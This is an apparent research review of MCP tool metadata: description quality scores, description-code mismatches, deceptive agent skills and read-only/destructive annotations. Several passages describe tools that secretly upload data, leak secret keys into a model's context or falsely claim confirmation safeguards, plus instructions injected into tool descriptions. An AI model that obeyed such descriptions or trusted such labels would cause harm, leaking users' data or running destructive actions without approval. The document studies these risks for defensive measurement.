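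An evaluation published on Glama's *Ready APIs* page covers a tool whose schema explained the format of a US address. The tool's description added nothing to that explanation, but the grader still gave it a baseline score of 3 for parameters because the schema already covered the format. Under a literal reading of the jury's rubric, the same entry could have scored 1.

In the conference slides *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*, Shree gives results for Glama's directory and also uses 3 as the threshold for a smell.

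| Quality | Hasan and colleagues, below 3 | Shree, below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 56.0% | 4.0% |
| Parameters | 84.3% | 14.0% |
| Usage guidelines | 89.3% | 44.5% |
| Completeness | 79.1% | 32.8% |
| Limitations (jury) or behavior (Glama) | 89.8% | 46.1% |

The rows match only roughly, especially the last one. Limitations cover what a tool can't do, while Glama's behavior dimension also covers what a call changes. The tools are different too, and it isn't clear how many Glama scored. The slides give 228,000 in one place, but their table of grades adds up to 362,226. Glama's system also stops before grading if a tool has no description, so the percentages may leave out some of the worst entries.

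Those differences can hardly explain the gap between 56% and 4% for purpose. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found only one empty or uninformative description in 1,856, which also suggests that nearly all tools state their basic function. PayPal's "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." is an example. On a plain reading, the rubric requires no more than this for a purpose score of 3, but the three small models in the jury seem to have scored more strictly. The finding that 56% of tools have an unclear purpose is therefore weak evidence that agents can't tell what those tools are for.

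The finding that tools lack usage guidance is more convincing because it appears under every method, though the rates vary. The jury found the problem in 89.3% of tools and Glama's grader in 44.5%. Wang and colleagues' counts for missing and confusing trigger conditions add up to at most 42% of all 10,831 servers, if servers are the unit. The share of tools where the gap matters is probably closer to 44.5% than to 89.3%, because a tool with no close alternative may need little guidance beyond a clear purpose. A tool for cancelling bookings, however, needs a description that distinguishes it from one for moving them.

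The way Glama combines its scores can hide this problem. Glama gives purpose a weight of 25%, usage guidelines and behavior 20% each, parameters 15%, and conciseness and completeness 10% each. Suppose a tool scores 5 for purpose and conciseness, 3 for parameters and completeness, and 2 for usage guidelines and behavior. Its overall score is

$$0.25(5) + 0.10(5) + 0.15(3) + 0.10(3) + 0.20(2) + 0.20(2) = 3.3$$

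Glama's passing mark is 3.0, so the tool passes comfortably despite having two smells. Under the jury study's rule, either smell alone would make it fail. This difference helps explain why 73.5% of tools pass in Glama's directory when only 2.9% are free of smells in the jury study. A weighted average is a poor guide for an agent, because a clear statement of purpose can't make up for a missing warning about what the call changes.

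Glama guards against a similar problem across tools on the same server. It calculates the server's tool definition score by giving 60% of the weight to the mean tool score and 40% to the lowest. One bad definition alongside twenty good ones therefore lowers the server's score more than it would in a simple average.

### Short descriptions and missing examples

Under the jury's rubric, a one-sentence description can't reach 3 for length and completeness, however well it is written. Most published descriptions are about that long. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) reports a median of 10 tokens for MCP tools, roughly the length of "Retrieves the content of a specific email." Nine in ten have no more than 48 tokens, and these figures exclude empty descriptions. A simple script that counts sentences would therefore find a length smell in about the same share of descriptions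 as the three language models did (79.1%), with less computation.

A short description is a problem only if the missing sentences would have been useful. The specification's "Add two numbers" would fail a length test even though it is long enough for its purpose. Glama handles this better by expecting more documentation for complicated tools than for simple ones. Wang and colleagues treat irrelevant detail as a fault and counted 2,904 cases of it, so a developer who pads a description to pass one survey's criteria could fail the other's.

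Short descriptions also cause several smells at once. A ten-token description cannot cover limitations, usage guidelines and parameters as well as a purpose. The six percentages in the jury study therefore all partly measure how short the descriptions are, so they don't represent six separate problems.

The rubric is less clear about examples. As written, it does not penalize a description for having none. A description scores 5 if it is clear on its own, with or without examples, and 1 if it gives examples with no explanation. Most descriptions without examples should therefore score reasonably well, but 77.9% of tools scored below 3, and the median in the subset of 202 tools was 1.0.

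The jurors apparently marked tools down for having no examples, or for having descriptions too thin to explain the tool. Either reason would fit the low agreement of 0.62 on this component. A survey that reuses the rubric should rewrite or drop the component, particularly since Hasan and colleagues later found that agents did not do significantly worse without examples.

The jury study's main result still holds. Ignoring both parameters and examples raises the share of tools without a smell from 2.9% to only 7.5%, and ignoring limitations as well raises it to 10.4%. The largest increase, to 44%, comes from also ignoring usage guidelines, which leaves only purpose. The headline figure of 97.1% of tools with at least one smell therefore depends mainly on the view that nearly every description should cover when to use the tool. Anthropic's guidance supports that view, but only four of the 15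 other sources mentioned it.

### Tools with no description at all

The surveys also disagree on how many tools lack a description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* found no description for 2,170 of 19,200 tools (11.3%) in Python source code. Afsar asked running servers for their tools and found no description for 7 of 2,766 (0.25%). *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* collected 1,856 entries from running servers, and none had an empty description field.

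| Survey | Tools examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* | 19,200, Python source code | No tool description | 11.3% |
| Afsar | 2,766, running npm servers | No tool description | 0.25% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856, running popular servers | No tool description | 0% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856, running popular servers | Parameter explanations empty or uninformative | 9.7% |
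| Wang and colleagues | Source code of up to 10,831 servers | Parameters not described | 11.9%, if servers |
| Shree | 228,000 or more in Glama's directory | Parameters below 3, schema included | 14.0% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 856, running servers from earlier studies | Parameters below 3, schema possibly ignored | 84.3% |

Programming language is one likely reason the rates of missing descriptions differ. The official Python toolkit copies descriptions from docstrings, so a function without a docstring becomes a tool without a description, and the server still works. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* suggests that some developers don't realize this. Afsar's sample contained only JavaScript packages from npm, so this problem could not have appeared in it.

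The method could also be responsible. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* used a scanner that recognizes four ways of registering a tool in Python, including descriptions from docstrings. The scanner could still miss text the program puts together only when it runs. Source code collections also include abandoned projects, whereas a live survey covers only servers that start. Developers who keep a server working may well be more likely to describe its tools.

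The figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations because no survey in the table examined the same tools both ways. Someone could settle this by starting a few hundred of the Python servers and comparing the tool lists they return with what the scanner found in their code. If the descriptions are missing from the live lists too, the toolkit could solve much of the problem by warning developers when a function has no docstring. If they are present, the 11.3% mostly measures the scanner's limits.

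## Comparing descriptions with code to find unstated side effects

Reviewers can tell from a tool's description whether it mentions side effects, but they need the code to tell whether the tool has any. For example, "Search local files by name" is a complete description of a program that does only that. A developer could use the same description for a program that also uploads every search to a remote server, and a language model grading the text would give both the same score.

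*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a June 2026 study from Fudan University, compares the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code. Its opening example is a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have harmless reasons for this, such as improving later recommendations. But the description mentions only the weather, so neither the model nor the user is told that the tool keeps a history. Wang and colleagues counted 931 cases of undeclared behavior in addition to the missing side effects mentioned earlier. The Fudan study, however, defines its categories more precisely and includes a hand check of 400 results.

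### The definition and its seven subtypes

The Fudan researchers treat a tool as a pair, $T = (D, C)$, where $D$ is the name, input schema and description and $C$ is the code. They define description-code inconsistency (DCI) as

$$DCI(T) := (\Phi_{claim} \neq \Phi_{act}) \lor (\Psi_{act} \nsubseteq \Psi_{claim})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the tool's functions and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings. A tool is inconsistent if its described functions differ from its actual ones in either direction, or if it has an effect that the entry does not disclose.

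The rule for effects applies only to omissions. An entry that mentions no effects violates it if the code has any, but an entry that mentions an email the tool never sends does not. Annotations are not part of $D$, so a tool that deletes files and discloses this only through `destructiveHint` would still count as inconsistent. Excluding annotations is sensible, since they may never reach the model.

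The study divides inconsistencies into seven subtypes, four about functions and three about side effects, and illustrates them all with a file-search tool.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name. | Also searches cloud storage and adds the matches |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name. | Searches local files only |
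| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name. | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files. | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name. | Builds an index of the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | Search local files by name. | Gives every user of the computer full access to the folder before searching |
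| Data leakage | Search local files by name. | Also uploads the search text to a remote server |

Five of the seven rows have the same description, which would also be accurate for a search tool with no unstated side effects. Only the ambiguous description looks faulty to someone who hasn't read the code.

Functions and side effects are sometimes hard to separate. For example, a tool that secretly searches cloud storage also sends the file name to an outside service, but the study classes it under functionality. The researchers assign each inconsistent tool to one main subtype even when it has several faults, which affects the count of side effects.

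### Gathering the code

The function that runs when a model calls a tool is often short and calls other functions to do most of the work. The study's detector, DCIChecker, starts at that function and follows its calls to others in the same project, up to three levels deep. This is usually deep enough, since about 85% of the call chains in the 9,975 tools the researchers traced ended within two levels. Of the 35,780 further calls at the third level, only 4.7% led to more of the project's own code.

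DCIChecker skips common libraries for tasks such as arithmetic and date handling. It separately lists calls that could have side effects, with their arguments where it can determine them. It found 7,562 of these calls in 4,479 tools. Nearly half used the network, and only 344 were file operations. Another 2,653 read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

The collected code includes only the project's own code, which is a serious limit for tools that pass requests to a web service. In the invented room-booking example, the booking service would probably send the cancellation emails, so the tool's code would contain only a request to cancel the booking. Comparing the description with that code can't reveal the emails unless the model doing the comparison already knows how the service behaves.

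### Asking in both directions

DCIChecker gives the entry and the collected code to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, in two separate prompts. One tells the model to act as a specialist in finding descriptions that match their code, and the other as a specialist in finding mismatches. Each answer contains a verdict, an explanation and, for a mismatch, the subtype. If the answers agree on the verdict and any subtype, DCIChecker accepts the verdict. Otherwise, a third prompt asks the model to arbitrate by examining the code and description before the two explanations, and to disregard trivial differences.

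The direction of the question makes a large difference. The researchers checked 400 real tools by hand and found that 197 were inconsistent. The counts of flagged tools below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Method | Tools flagged | Correctly flagged | Share of the 197 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a match | 97 | 93 | 47% |
| Looking for a mismatch | 250 | 197 | 100% |
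| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 97% |

All three rows use the same model, entries and code, so a survey that checked only whether descriptions match their code could report half as many faulty tools as one that used both questions. Nothing in its results would reveal the problem. The arbitration step must also have dropped five faulty tools, because the search for mismatches had found all five that the full method missed.

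The researchers also tested DCIChecker on 40 artificial mismatches of each subtype, 280 in total. A language model altered tools whose descriptions were accurate, and an expert picked the best version of each. DCIChecker flagged 119 of the 120 undeclared side effects but only 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions. Real side effects are probably harder to find, because the artificial ones all started from a clear description and accurate code.

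Security scanners are a poor substitute for comparing descriptions with code, because secure code can still do something that its description omits. Semgrep flagged 5 of the 197 real cases and Bandit flagged 34; both look for insecure code. Two scanners made for agent tools, MCP-Shield and Agent Scan, flagged 21 and 50 respectively.

### Results for 17,030 tools

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* reports 1,907 tools whose descriptions did not match their code, or 11.2% of the tools with descriptions. Of the 2,214 Python servers studied, 775 (35.0%) had at least one such tool. The most common fault was overclaimed functionality, at 35.4% of cases, and the four functional subtypes together made up 75.2%.

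Undeclared side effects were the main fault in the remaining 24.8%, about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those with descriptions. The true share is probably higher, for two reasons besides the hidden behavior of web services. First, a tool with both kinds of fault may count only under functionality, and five of the eight real cases printed in the study have both. Second, DCIChecker's prompts are narrower than the formal definition, because they count a state mutation only when the description implies that the tool is read-only. "Cancel a booking." does not imply that, so even if the emails were visible in that tool's code, the model would miss them unless it recognized them as undeclared functionality.

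The faults were concentrated on relatively few servers. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the total but accounted for 60.3% of the cases. The study's other counts imply that 427 servers had exactly one inconsistent tool and 165 had exactly two. Some of this concentration may reflect server size, since having more tools creates more chances for an inconsistency.

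Inconsistent tools on the same server also tended to have the same kind of mistake. On servers with several such tools, 66% of the cases belonged to the server's most common subtype. The researchers suggest that shared templates and writing habits are responsible. That is plausible, but the 66% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most common subtype on a server with two cases always covers at least half of them.

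### Two calculations

The 97% in the earlier table is DCIChecker's reported *recall*, the share of faulty tools that it finds. It comes from a sample of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had not. The researchers found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 faulty tools that it had missed among the rest.

In the full set, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Each missed tool in the sample therefore represents many more tools than each detected one does. Applying the two error rates to the full set gives

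$$\text{correctly flagged} \approx 1{,}907 \times \frac{192}{200} \approx 1{,}831$$

$$\text{missed} \approx 15{,}123 \times \frac{5}{200} \approx 378$$

The total is about 2,209 inconsistent tools, so

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1{,}831}{2{,}209} \approx 83\% \qquad \text{prevalence} \approx \frac{2{,}209}{17{,}030} \approx 13\%$$

These estimates depend on five missed tools. The 95% confidence interval around 5 in 200 runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put recall between 68% and 94% and prevalence between 11% and 16%. The study's figure of 11.2% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. About one in 40 unflagged tools still has a mismatch, so a clean result from the detector is also less reassuring than one would expect from a recall of 97%.

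The second calculation concerns an agent that uses several servers. If 35% of servers have at least one inconsistent tool, the chance that an agent connected to five servers has access to at least one such tool is

$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 88\%$$

This assumes that the five servers are drawn independently and at random from those in the study, but users don't choose servers that way. A user with access to a faulty tool may also never call it. For five tools drawn at random from the 17,030, the chance that at least one has an inconsistency is about 45%, and the chance that at least one has an undeclared side effect as its main fault is about 13%.

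### Eight real cases

The Fudan researchers use their eight cases to illustrate five consequences: failed tasks, unexpected actions, unnoticed load on a system, harm to privacy and opportunities for malicious use. They inspected the code but did not run the tools against live systems, so the cases show what could happen to an agent rather than accidents that occurred.

The clearest privacy case is a tool described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", whose code uploads the PDF to an outside service. The researchers take the description to mean that the conversion happens on the user's computer, although "local" could just as well describe where the file is. On either reading, someone converting a confidential contract would not learn from the entry that the file leaves their machine. Another document tool's description begins "Sends document to Unstructured", which discloses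 a similar upload. The researchers list that tool because its description doesn't mention a smaller side effect, the intermediate files it saves, which can pile up on the disk.

A third tool supposedly repeats the user's message, but it adds the value of a setting named `SECRET_KEY` to the reply. The secret then enters the model's context and could end up in a log or in a later call to another tool.

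Two descriptions mention safeguards that the code lacks. One, for a tool that places orders on the MAX exchange, includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code submits the order immediately. The developer may have been thinking of the prompt that a host application can show, but a server can't guarantee that every host will show one. The other description claims that a tool runs queries "safely" on a salaries database, but the tool runs any command it receives and makes the changes permanent. Claiming a safeguard that doesn't exist can be more dangerous than omitting a warning, because it gives the model a reason to go ahead.

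The other three cases are less dramatic. A tool for saving generated code to a file also makes that file executable, so the computer can run it as a program. A tool whose description is about weather forecasts fetches exchange rates, perhaps because someone copied the text from another tool. The third tool, described as "Process some data.", only inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. An agent that chose either of the last two would probably just fail at its task.

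### MCPDiff

Four months before the Fudan study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a detector called MCPDiff to more than four times as many servers. The two studies measure different things.

| | MCPDiff | DCIChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10,240 | 2,214, all in Python |
| Text examined | README and manifest files | Tool entries |
| Code examined | Whole repository | Code that each tool calls |
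| Overclaimed functionality | Set aside | Counted |
| Verdict | One of four match levels per server | Consistent, or a subtype, per tool |
| Mismatch rate | 13.6% of servers | 11.2% of described tools, 35.0% of servers |

MCPDiff's rate counts 1,079 servers rated a "partial match" and 314 rated a "rare match". Including the further third of servers that fell just short of a full match would raise the rate to 48%, so the result depends heavily on which levels of match it includes.

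The choice of text to compare with the code matters even more. People read the README before installing a server, while a model normally receives the tool entries. Li and colleagues found that the documentation of `longport-mcp`, a server for a trading service, omitted functions for placing and cancelling orders. Someone installing the server might not realize that it can trade, but the agent has the information it needs if each function has its own clear tool entry.

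The opposite problem arises when a function exists in the repository but no tool uses it. Li and colleagues also report an undocumented function in `mcpx-py`, a framework for building MCP software, that can stop any running program. This function endangers an agent's user only if a tool call can reach it. DCIChecker's narrower selection of code is therefore better suited to questions about agents, while MCPDiff's broader selection is better suited to reviewing a package before installation.

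In the MCPDiff data, partial and rare matches together made up about 25% of servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars (26 of 105), compared with 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten. Popular projects may be larger, with more code for a README to leave out. Among marketplaces, the rate ranged from 11% for mcp_world to 22% for mcpmarket.

The Fudan researchers used MCPDiff as a baseline, rebuilding it from the published method because they had no suitable version to run. Their version flagged 90 of the 197 real inconsistent tools, while DCIChecker flagged 192. The comparison heavily favors DCIChecker, since those 192 tools entered the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them. The test also includes overclaimed and ambiguous descriptions, which MCPDiff does not target. On the artificial examples, the rebuilt MCPDiff flagged 38 of 40 data leaks but only 3 of 40 ambiguous descriptions.

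Repeating the Fudan survey poses a similar difficulty. Meng, Zheng and colleagues left its detector, DCIChecker, out of their comparison in *SkillConsist* in August 2026 because they found no public implementation. The Fudan paper prints its prompts, though, so another team could rebuild the detector.

### Neglect and deception

Comparing a tool's description with its code can reveal a mismatch but not its cause. Developers may change the code and forget to update the description, describe a feature they plan to add later, or hide a function on purpose. The Fudan researchers count all of these cases alike and avoid accusing individual maintainers. The large share of overclaimed functionality is consistent with ordinary neglect, although an attacker could also exaggerate what a tool does so that agents choose it more often.

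The best available figures on intent concern agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that teach an agent a particular task. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compared declared and actual capabilities in 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry. Using rules and a language model, they attributed 81.1% of 163,754 mismatches to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. These are shares of mismatches, so one malicious skill can contribute many. The classifier also inferred intent from the package alone, without information about its author.

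Combinations of actions were more revealing than single omissions. Wu, Li and Liu found that a high share of skills that collect data, disguise it and send it elsewhere looked adversarial, compared with only 8% of the cases in which a skill read one file and wrote another without declaring it.

The same study found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of skills, but that figure would be a poor guide to MCP tools. Other studies of skills report much lower rates because they count fewer things as mismatches:

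- He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, had people review all 4,556 skills in their dataset and confirmed undisclosed security-relevant behavior in 9.4%. In another 24.3%, the description was merely less detailed than the code, as when it mentions a report but not the file the report goes into. They did not count these as inconsistent.
- Meng and colleagues found inconsistencies in 259 of the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. Across their full set of 633 skills, reviewers marked 218 declared behaviors that the skill did not implement and only 41 implemented behaviors that it did not declare.

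Mismatches can still help find malicious packages. Meng and colleagues tested this on 133 skills, 84 of them malicious. Adding medium- and high-risk inconsistencies to an existing screening method raised the share of malicious skills it caught from 50.0% to 63.1% and lowered its precision from 97.7% to 96.4%. Comparing descriptions with code can also expose attacks that insert instructions into the description of a harmless tool. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, report 93.8% accuracy on 503 tampered and untampered tools.

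## Counting the labels that say whether a tool is read-only or destructive

The Fudan study leaves annotations out of its comparison with code, but annotations are the easiest part of a tool entry to survey. The four behavioral hints are true-or-false fields, so a script can count them without anyone judging the wording. Even so, published figures for the share of tools with no annotations range from 26% to 82%. In one large survey, a single publisher's tools change that share by more than 20 percentage points.

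### True, false and missing

To count annotations, researchers request the tool list from each running server and record the hints in it. Source code is harder to use because developers can set hints through shared constants and lookup tables, which a simple search of the code can miss. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to account for such hints in *When Neither Side Confirms*.

A developer can set each hint to true, set it to false or leave it out. The official Model Context Protocol C# toolkit stores an omitted hint as null, which keeps it distinct from true and false, and specifies which value a client should then assume.

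A survey also needs to distinguish missing labels from explicit ones. Reading a missing `destructiveHint` as false makes unlabeled tools look harmless, while filling in the protocol's default of true makes them all look destructive. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, 3.1% of tools were labeled destructive and 26.0% had no annotations. Filling in the defaults would raise the reported destructive share to at least 29.1%, more than nine times the share that developers had labeled that way.

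Even an explicit value doesn't prove that a developer thought about the tool. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a library of scientific tools, sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false by default. Those values suit database lookups, but they reverse the protocol's cautious defaults. If a developer added a tool that writes data and forgot to change these values, both labels would be wrong, but a census would still count the tool as labeled.

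### 98,291 remote tools

In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov recorded the hints of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry, without calling any of them. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, so they report their main results with and without that publisher.

| Tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
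| `destructiveHint` on a tool labeled read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` on any other tool | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A label declaring the tool destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

In the registry, 65.8% of tools have a `destructiveHint`, but most of those are also labeled read-only, and the protocol gives the hint no meaning on read-only tools. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` that a host could use.

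Developers have practical reasons to set `destructiveHint` even on read-only tools, where it doesn't apply. OpenAI requires it on every tool submitted to its directory. DaleSeo describes another reason in *Set destructiveHint in tool annotations*. A server that turns GraphQL operations into tools had labeled its queries read-only and omitted `destructiveHint`, as the protocol allows. OpenAI's software didn't appear to handle the omission correctly, so DaleSeo explicitly set the hint to false.

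The 3.1% figure is a poor estimate of the share of tools that are destructive. Yao and colleagues used language models to read the code of 40 repositories from the registry and list every tool. The models classified 319 of the 1,519 tools (21%) as destructive, under a definition that includes sending messages and running arbitrary commands. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the repositories are a different sample and the definition is broader than the protocol's. Still, the large gap suggests that many tools capable of serious damage have no label to warn a host.

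### One publisher with 44,227 tools

The publisher behind 45.0% of the tools appears in the registry as `io.github.pipeworx-io`. It runs 1,274 of the 4,838 servers that responded, and all of its 44,227 tools have all four hints. Every unlabeled tool therefore belongs to somebody else. Removing the publisher leaves the number of unlabeled tools unchanged but nearly halves the total:

$$\frac{0.260 \times 98{,}291}{98{,}291 - 44{,}227} \approx \frac{25{,}556}{54{,}064} \approx 47\%$$

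Both percentages are correct. The 26% describes the tools on offer, while the 47% is a better guide to what other developers do. The 47% is also better for tracking whether labeling is becoming more common, because the 26% could change sharply if this one publisher added or withdrew servers.

The same publisher also dominates the values of the hints. Each of the four hints has three states, which gives $3^4 = 81$ possible combinations, and 66 of them occur. The most common one (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers, so about 80% of the publisher's tools, some 35,000, must have it. These labels may well be right if most of those tools are lookups. But if the labels come from a template, as Trofimov and Novikov believe, a single mistake could mislabel thousands of tools.

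Other developers vary their labels. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of hints. But the variation is limited. On the median server that uses hints, the most common combination covers 79.4% of the tools.

### 194 local servers

In Afsar's random sample of local npm servers, 1,626 of the 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no annotations. Developers annotated either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122 servers). An earlier, unreleased run of the study found four partly annotated servers among 214, so they exist but are rare.

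This pattern makes the 58.8% much less precise than it looks. If all 2,766 tools were independent observations, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.588 \times 0.412}{2{,}766}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points either way. But the sample really contains only 194 independent choices, one for each server with tools, and with 194 in place of 2,766 the margin is 6.9 points.

Even that margin is too small for a percentage of tools, because some servers contribute far more tools than others. If the developer of the 300-tool server had made the opposite choice about labels, the result would have changed by 300/2,766, or nearly 11 points. Allowing for the servers' unequal sizes, the margin is at least 11 points. The percentage of servers is steadier because each server counts once. Of the 194 servers, 122 (62.9%) had no labels, with a margin of about 7 points.

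The better figure for Afsar's hand-picked servers, 41.5%, comes from only 16 working servers. If those developers also label either all of their tools or none, the margin of error is about 24 points, and the 17-point difference from the random draw could easily be due to chance.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found that 82.5% of tools on 100 popular servers had no annotations. This is a worse result than in Afsar's random sample, so popularity is evidently not a reliable sign of good labeling.

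| Survey | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, hand-picked servers | about 200 | 41.5% |
| Afsar, random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities*, popular servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The much larger November census by Pouryousef and colleagues has no comparable figure, but its filtering results give a minimum for the share of tools without a `readOnlyHint`. To avoid calling tools that might change something, the researchers accepted only tools that were labeled read-only or, if that label was missing, had a verb for reading in their names. They accepted 159,886 tools on their names alone and rejected 186,958 that had neither signal, so at least 29% of the 1,179,788 tools had no `readOnlyHint`. The true share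 could be far higher, because the paper doesn't break down the tools it excluded for other reasons.

Missing labels would matter most to a host that followed the protocol's defaults. Yao and colleagues estimated what would happen if 25 popular open-source applications asked the user before every call, except to tools labeled read-only or non-destructive. A simple program had flagged some tools as possibly destructive when they were not. The share of cases in which the user would be asked about such a tool rose from 32.5% to 82.6%. Most hosts avoid these interruptions by ignoring the label. `destructiveHint` made no difference to an ordinary call in 39 of the 41 open-source hosts and developer toolkits the researchers examined.

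### Whether the labels are correct

No published study appears to have checked a large random sample of annotations against the tools' behavior and reported how many are wrong. Trofimov and Novikov recorded only what servers declare. The best available evidence comes from two studies designed to measure something else.

Yao and colleagues estimated how often a destructive call would go ahead without a person's approval. They took 1,000 repositories from the official registry, used a program to flag tools that looked destructive, and had two language models read the code of a sample. A third model settled disagreements, and 269 tools counted as destructive. If every host asked for approval except for tools labeled read-only or non-destructive, 5.4% of destructive calls would still go ahead without it, because the tools were mislabeled and had no confirmation step of their own. Including the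 destructive tools that the program had failed to flag raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

Both figures are shares of all destructive tools, including those with no label, so neither is the error rate of the labels. Yao and colleagues estimate that about 20% of destructive tools have a correct destructive label and no other safeguard. Compared with the 10.6% that have a reassuring label, this would mean that roughly one in three labels on destructive tools is wrong. That ratio is very rough, since the 95% interval around the 20% runs from 6% to 44%.

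Some of the apparent error also comes from differing definitions. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive because nobody can take it back. Under the protocol, `destructiveHint: false` means that a tool only adds things, and a sent email is arguably an addition. A developer could therefore follow the protocol exactly and still be counted in the 10.6%. The models also sometimes applied the destructive label too broadly. Two people who checked their work disagreed with the models on 5 of the 56 tools the reviewers were sure about, and in each case the model had called a reversible or harmless action destructive.

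*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated 536 tools on 20 servers by how far a person could reverse a successful call, using five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. For the 481 tools where this rating could be compared with one derived from the annotations, the two differed in 118 cases (24.5%).

That 24.5% isn't an error rate either, because the labels themselves could be right. The annotations led to a more severe rating in 85 of the 118 cases, and 81 of those came from a crude rule that treats any tool as irreversible if it can both change things and interact with the outside world.

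Of the 292 tools labeled read-only, Waghmare and Sufi rated 280 as having no effect and 12 (4%) as changing or disclosing something, including ten whose effects they considered irreversible. Some of those ten labels may still be correct, because the ratings treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, while `readOnlyHint` covers only changes. The ratings are also drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. When one researcher reviewed 148 ratings, again with AI suggestions, only 75 matched the original class.

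Reviewers at the large AI companies see many wrong labels but publish few numbers. OpenAI lists incorrect or missing labels as a common reason for rejecting submissions to its directory. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations and gives no figure for incorrect ones. Some errors probably come from honest confusion. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer whose submission had the same problem could not work out which value to set.

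A wrong label does more damage the more the software trusts it. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that manages an agent's tool calls using more detailed labels than MCP's, including the type of effect and how to compensate for it. With correct labels, no irreversible actions got through in 200 trials. When tools were labeled with the wrong type of effect, 17 got through, and when the compensation instructions were missing, 35 did. None got through when labels overstated how much a tool affects. Overcautious labels are therefore the safer mistake, though they can slow an agent down or interrupt its user.

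### What complete labels leave out

Even when all four hints are set correctly, a host may lack the information it needs to recover from a mistake. The hints cannot express whether an action can be undone, how to retry it safely, or how to check later whether it happened.

`destructiveHint` indicates whether a tool removes things or only adds them, not whether its action can be reversed. Deleting a file is destructive, even though a backup may bring it back. Posting a message only adds something, but deleting the post won't make people forget what they read. No combination of hints identifies a compensable action, which is one that can be made up for at a known cost, such as a mistaken charge that can be refunded. Waghmare and Sufi's comparison included 13 such tools, and all 13 fell into another class when classified by their annotations.

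Adding a true-or-false hint for "can be undone" would only partly help, because the answer often depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. No single label for "close tab" would have been right in every case.

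Undoing an action can also do harm. In a test with files, the researchers saved a copy, let an agent edit the file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else and then restored the copy, which erased both edits. A merge that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. A useful label would need to describe the recovery method and when it works.

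The vocabulary offers some help only with retries, through `idempotentHint`. For a tool that pays invoices, the accurate value is usually false, since two calls make two payments. Services can prevent this with an *idempotency key*, a unique reference sent with each payment that lets the service recognize a repeat. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the annotations have no place for such a key. A developer can mention it only in the input schema or the description, and the model or host has to get the details separately for each tool.

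A lost reply shows why a key is needed. If an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the host doesn't know whether the payment went through. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get back money it never spent. The host needs a way to look up the payment, but no hint indicates whether one exists.

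The protocol's November 2025 revision added an experimental feature called *tasks* that covers part of this need. The server returns a reference number for a long-running job, and the host can use it to check whether the job has finished. But if the connection drops before the reference number arrives, the host can't tell whether the job started. Cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already done.

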